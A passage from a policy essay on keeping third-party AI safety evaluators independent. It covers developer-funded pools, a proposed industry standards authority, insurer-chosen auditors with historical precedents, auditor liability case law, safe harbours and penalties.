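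Rivalry among contributors offers some protection, because three of them may be happy to see a fourth receive a bad report, but it doesn't help with practices they all share. A pool might support a harsh finding about one company's security but avoid studying whether any of them should let AI systems carry out research without supervision.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that putting a charity between evaluators and their funders removes influence. The essay maps ties among AI companies, their wealthy investors, the charities that some of these investors finance, and evaluators, whose staff often come from the same companies and charities. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies had similar ties to the groups that assess their pollution. The essay documents shared money and careers but does not show that anyone altered a finding.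 Still, public trust depends partly on appearances, and a pool financed by developers would raise the same question about independence.

### The existing fund and a planned authority

Developers already contribute to one pool, which supports research rather than company audits. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund of more than $10 million, set up in October 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. Researchers propose their own projects. In December 2025 the fund announced 11 grants totaling more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The recipients included Apollo Research, SecureBio, FAR.AI and Faculty, which now leads Accenture's work at Anthropic. The average grant would pay for about one person for a year.

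The independent Meridian Institute ran the fund at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the developers' Frontier Model Forum took over managing it. A fund can therefore lose its independent administrator even if nobody plans a takeover. The rules of a larger fund should name a successor in advance, or require contributors to keep paying while an outside body finds one.

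Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a body that could have more power over auditors. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that in September 2026 they hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would operate without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAFA is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, although FINRA answers to the SEC.

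SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not settled who could join or whether SAFA would run tests itself. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI foundation's board, but the organisers had not yet approached everyone under consideration.

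Certification by SAFA could keep incompetent evaluators out of the market. It could also give three developers a joint say over who may audit them, which is more power than any one of them has now. If SAFA later also collected fees, an evaluator that offended SAFA's founders could lose both its certificate and its income. An outside body that handled appeals and published the reasons for each refusal would make such retaliation harder to hide.

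## Making someone else's money depend on the audit: insurance and auditor liability

An insurer loses money if an evaluator misses a danger and the insurer has promised to pay for the resulting harm, while a pooled fund that chooses an evaluator loses nothing. The law professor Gabriel Weil therefore argues, in the AI Frontiers essay on private verifiers, that insurers should choose and pay the people who examine AI developers. Another approach is to make auditors pay when a careless report causes a loss. Both approaches require the insurer or auditor to have enough money at stake to care whether the audit is right, and few insurers or evaluators can stake that much on frontier AI.

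### Why an insurer wants bad news

Liability insurance pays people harmed by the policyholder. Suppose a developer wants $200 million of cover for a year, and an insurer estimates a 2% chance of having to pay it all. The insurer's expected loss is $4 million, so it charges $5 million. An auditor then finds that users can easily get around the developer's safeguards, and the insurer raises its estimate to 5%, which makes its expected loss $10 million.

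If the auditor hides the problem, the insurer charges $5 million for a policy that will cost it $10 million on average. If the auditor reports it, the insurer can charge $11 million, refuse coverage or require a repair. If the repair costs $2 million and brings the risk back to 2%, the developer pays $7 million in total instead of $11 million. The insurer doesn't want false alarms either, because a developer that is quoted too much will go elsewhere.

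In the model, an auditor working for the insurer can report a problem without losing its paying client. It still needs access to the developer, but the insurer can make access a condition of cover. This condition works only if the developer needs the policy, which is why Weil wants the law to require developers to have one.

The insurer's interests change after an accident, when it can save money by showing that the developer broke the policy's terms. A developer that expects this may be less frank with the insurer's auditor. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also warns that a liability insurer can reduce claims by preventing harm or by making fault harder to prove. He cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who buried damaging information. An AI insurer that acted the same way might tell its auditor to put less in writing.

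### From company accounts to steam boilers

The accounting scholar Joshua Ronen proposed a similar scheme for company accounts after Enron. Under the plan in *A proposed corporate governance reform* (Ronen, 2006), companies would stop appointing and paying auditors and would instead buy financial statement insurance, which would compensate investors for losses caused by misrepresentation in the accounts. The insurer would hire the auditor, and the company would publish its cover and premium, which would reflect its risk (PropertyCasualty360, *Can Insurance Solve The Auditing Dilemma?*, 2002).

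If two companies each bought $100 million of cover, and one paid $500,000 while the other paid $3 million, investors would learn which one the insurer considered riskier without seeing the auditor's files. Published premiums could be similarly useful in AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but readers would have learned from a published premium how an insurer with money at stake judged such evidence, at least for the harms the policy covered.

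Ronen's plan did not replace the usual arrangement, in which companies hire and pay their own auditors. *Financial Statements Insurance* (2013) noted that this arrangement continued after the post-Enron reforms. Evidence on inspections run by insurers therefore has to come from other industries.

Boiler insurance is one working precedent. In the 1850s, American steam boilers exploded almost once every four days, according to Munich Re, which now owns the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Hartford, founded in 1866, sold insurance together with inspections by its own staff, so the company that inspected a boiler would also pay if it exploded. In January 1871 its inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, according to *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (HackerNoon, 2023), a reprint of the original report.

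It is harder to tell whether the inspections prevented explosions. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported in 1869 that only one of the 2,500 boilers in Hartford's care had been damaged in a month, and that one slightly. But Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* cited Hartford's records of 170 explosions across the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people. Explosions were more frequent than in the 1850s, though the country had many more boilers by 1880, and the total does not separate insured and uninsured boilers. Even a lower rate among insured boilers might only mean that careful owners bought insurance.

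Research on drivers separates these two explanations better. Trout cites an American study in which safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor them, and then became 30% safer once monitored. But he also cites research showing that insurers who cover company directors against claims of misconduct often do little to prevent it. Directors' insurance resembles Ronen's proposal more closely than boiler insurance does, because signs that a director may mislead investors are usually harder to verify than a crack in a boiler.

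### An insurer with four customers

Hartford insured thousands of boilers, so a single explosion was unlikely to ruin it. An insurer of frontier developers might have four customers and face losses larger than its capital.

A large customer has less power over an insurer than over an auditor, because an insurer doesn't want to keep a customer at a loss. In the example above, an insurer that ignored the problem to keep the developer's business would lose $5 million a year on average. But the underwriter, the employee who sets the price, may still benefit from setting it too low. If an insurer charges for a 1-in-200 yearly chance of disaster when the true chance is 1 in 100, it still has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. The underwriter could collect ten annual bonuses before anyone noticed the mistake. Trout notes that some researchers suspect underwriters of underpricing slow-developing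 risks and leaving the losses to their successors.

Competition can make insurers less strict too. A developer that dislikes one insurer's inspection can seek a policy from another that asks fewer questions. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff on cyber insurance, where insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while their security requirements stayed shallow. CSIS, a Washington think tank, blames this partly on insurers' inability to see inside their customers' systems, and recommends licensed verifiers. Fathom, which promotes such verifiers, sponsored the research.

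Trout, who works for an AI insurer, proposes using concentration instead of reducing it. A single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover the few leading developers against catastrophes, so that they could not shop around. The American nuclear industry has such a mutual. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners created an institute to inspect one another's plants. Owners must belong to the institute to buy cover from the mutual, and the inspections affect their premiums. Trout adds that government regulators can still revoke a plant's licence if pressure from other owners fails.

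If four developers shared a mutual equally and one caused a $400 million loss, each would pay $100 million. The other three would want strict inspections of the fourth, but they would have less reason to let the mutual's auditors question a practice that all four shared. A pooled fund has the same weakness. A captive, an insurance company owned by the developer it covers, would be worse, because the auditor would again answer to the developer. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored captives. Trout would not let a developer meet an insurance requirement with a pure captive.

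Insurance works least well for the largest risks. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year. The expected annual loss is $100 million, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million bears only $500,000 of it. An audit that halved the risk would be worth $50 million a year to the public and $250,000 to the insurer. At the labour cost used earlier, $250,000 pays for about 28 weeks of one person's work, the amount of time METR spent on a single question at Anthropic.

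Weil accepts that insurers have no more at stake in such extreme risks than a paid auditor does. He would make them disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of whatever the premium doesn't reflect. Other proposals would put more money at stake:

- Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to make developers share the cost of one another's catastrophes, which might lead them to form mutuals, as many large American law firms have.
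- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn regular payments but put up money that a disaster could cost them.
- Trout (2024) proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on its risk.

These plans improve audits only if the people who stand to lose money can choose the auditor or insist on access. Thousands of bondholders would find it difficult to do either unless somebody acted for them.

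### AI cover in 2026

Many insurers spent 2026 preparing to drop AI risks. In January, Verisk, whose policy wording many American insurers use, made standard exclusions available. They apply to systems that learn from data and can create content such as text, images or code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) explains that one removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups had applied to use AI exclusions and that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests. Not every insurer will use them. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to.

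Other insurers cover AI unintentionally. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes writes that more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies not designed for it. An insurer that hasn't recognised a risk has no reason to pay for an audit of it.

Developers can buy much less cover than they might need. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay five times that to settle a single copyright case. Specialist insurers offered at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, already ties insurance to audits by requiring customers to obtain a certificate that depends on quarterly tests by outsiders. Hartford has also started selling AI liability insurance to small and medium businesses,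 according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the industry could write policies worth billions by 2030 if it coordinates. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS quotes, expect fears about insuring AI to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. But even a large market would not help if developers had little to insure against. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that owes nothing to the people it harms has no liability to insure. AI evaluators similarly have little or no liability to their readers.

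### Who can sue an auditor

The leading early American case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). The accounting firm Touche, Niven approved the accounts of a rubber importer and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. The accounts showed a net worth of about $1 million, but the importer was insolvent. Ultramares, which had relied on the accounts when it lent the importer money, sued the accountants.

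New York's highest court held that auditors did not owe damages for carelessness alone to Ultramares, a lender that had not hired them. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court let Ultramares pursue a fraud claim, because an auditor may commit fraud by vouching for figures without genuinely believing them.

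States have since differed on who can sue an auditor for carelessness. New York still generally requires some direct link between the auditor and the person who relied on the report. Many other states also let a limited group sue if the auditor knew that its client would give them the report for a particular purpose.

Under these rules, AI evaluators probably owe their readers little. A developer that hires an evaluator can sue it for breach of contract, though contracts for professional services often cap the damages. A hospital that reads a free report on the evaluator's website has no contract and belongs to no limited group. A report written for one named bank could therefore expose an evaluator to more liability than one published for everyone. The rule in many states also applies mainly to people who supply information in the course of business, so it is unclear whether it covers a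 nonprofit that takes no fee. Without an accepted standard for a rigorous audit, readers would also struggle to prove that an evaluator was careless.

Courts have been more willing to help people who suffer physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. A patient injured by an AI system might compare an evaluator's report to that seal. The comparison would be weaker if the report only described test results without endorsing the system.

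### How much a nonprofit can lose

Suppose the law did let readers sue for carelessness. A nonprofit evaluator with $20 million in assets has a 2% chance of losing a $500 million claim over a careless mistake. Another $1 million of testing would halve that chance.

| | If it could pay the whole claim | With only $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost without the tests | $10 million | $400,000 |
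| Expected cost with the tests | $5 million | $200,000 |
| Saving from the tests | $5 million | $200,000 |
| Worth spending $1 million? | Yes | No |

Raising the claim to $5 billion would change nothing, because the nonprofit still couldn't lose more than $20 million. Compulsory insurance would help. If the nonprofit had to carry $100 million of coverage, the tests would save its insurer $1 million, just enough to pay for them.

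Limited assets matter less once the evaluator knows about a problem and is deciding whether to report it. In the model, if the evaluator has four clients worth $1 million each, its $20 million in assets is more than enough to make reporting more profitable than silence when outsiders discover one hidden problem in ten, but not quite enough when they discover only one in fifty. Damages can therefore deter a small evaluator from hiding a problem that others are likely to discover, but they give it little reason to pay for more thorough tests.

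### Protecting honest evaluators

Heavier liability could drive evaluators away, as it led rating agencies to keep their ratings out of sale documents in 2010. Brundage and colleagues expect some evaluators to turn down the highest-risk systems, where an outside assessment would be most valuable. They propose safe harbours for auditors who follow best practice, but warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

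A safe harbour could follow the line the court drew in *Ultramares* between an honest mistake and a statement the auditor does not believe. To qualify, an evaluator would have to follow a standard such as AEF-1 and keep its records. It would lose protection if it knowingly made a false statement, made a statement it had no basis for, or left out a finding it knew would change its conclusion.

| What the evaluator did | Protected? |
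|---|---|
| Ran the tests it described and missed a danger | Yes |
| Had time for only half the planned tests, and wrote that in its report | Yes |
| Ran half the tests and wrote that it had run them all | No |
| Found a danger and left it out to keep its access | No |
| Had to redact a danger, and told readers that the redaction affected its conclusion | Yes |

This protection should cover lawsuits by developers as well as by readers. The developer would stay liable for harm its system caused, so injured people could still claim from the company best able to pay. Brundage and colleagues note that developers could promise now, without waiting for a law, not to sue good-faith evaluators or suspend their accounts, much as companies already protect researchers who report security flaws.

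An investigator would also need a way to find out what the evaluator knew. Draft reports and test records would help, as would whistleblower protections like those in California's law on auditors.

Some bills would protect developers too, which is riskier. Ohio's House Bill 628, as CSIS describes it, would make it harder to sue a developer over a risk that a licensed body had verified. The developer would lose this protection if it had misled the verifier or hidden a serious risk that it discovered later, so it would have a reason to be candid. But Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad legal protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

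### Penalties short of damages

A regulator can penalize in other ways evaluators that could never pay large damages. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The new body would inspect AI audits and could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation.

Taking back fees is a moderate penalty. If the evaluator with four equal clients had to return one client's worth of fees, its expected cost of hiding a problem would rise from 0.15 to 0.25, still below the 0.5 cost of reporting it. If a multi-year contract also halved the risk of losing the client, reporting would cost 0.25 too, so the two measures together would be just enough to remove the financial advantage of hiding the problem. The returned fees should go to a regulator or to another evaluator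 that redoes the work, because a developer that received them could profit by accusing its evaluator of dishonesty.

Loss of a licence is much harsher and, like Andersen's collapse, would also hurt people who had no part in the bad audit.

A public correction costs the evaluator less than damages and helps readers sooner. It can reach a hospital before the hospital installs the model, whereas damages usually come years after the harm. A regulator can also order a correction for an honest mistake without first proving who was at fault.

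Evaluators would have more reason to correct their errors if they could keep their fees by doing so promptly. In American aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers who report near misses similarly get limited protection from enforcement, and they file tens of thousands of reports a year, according to CSIS. METR has no fees to return, but donors who read a public correction could still stop giving.
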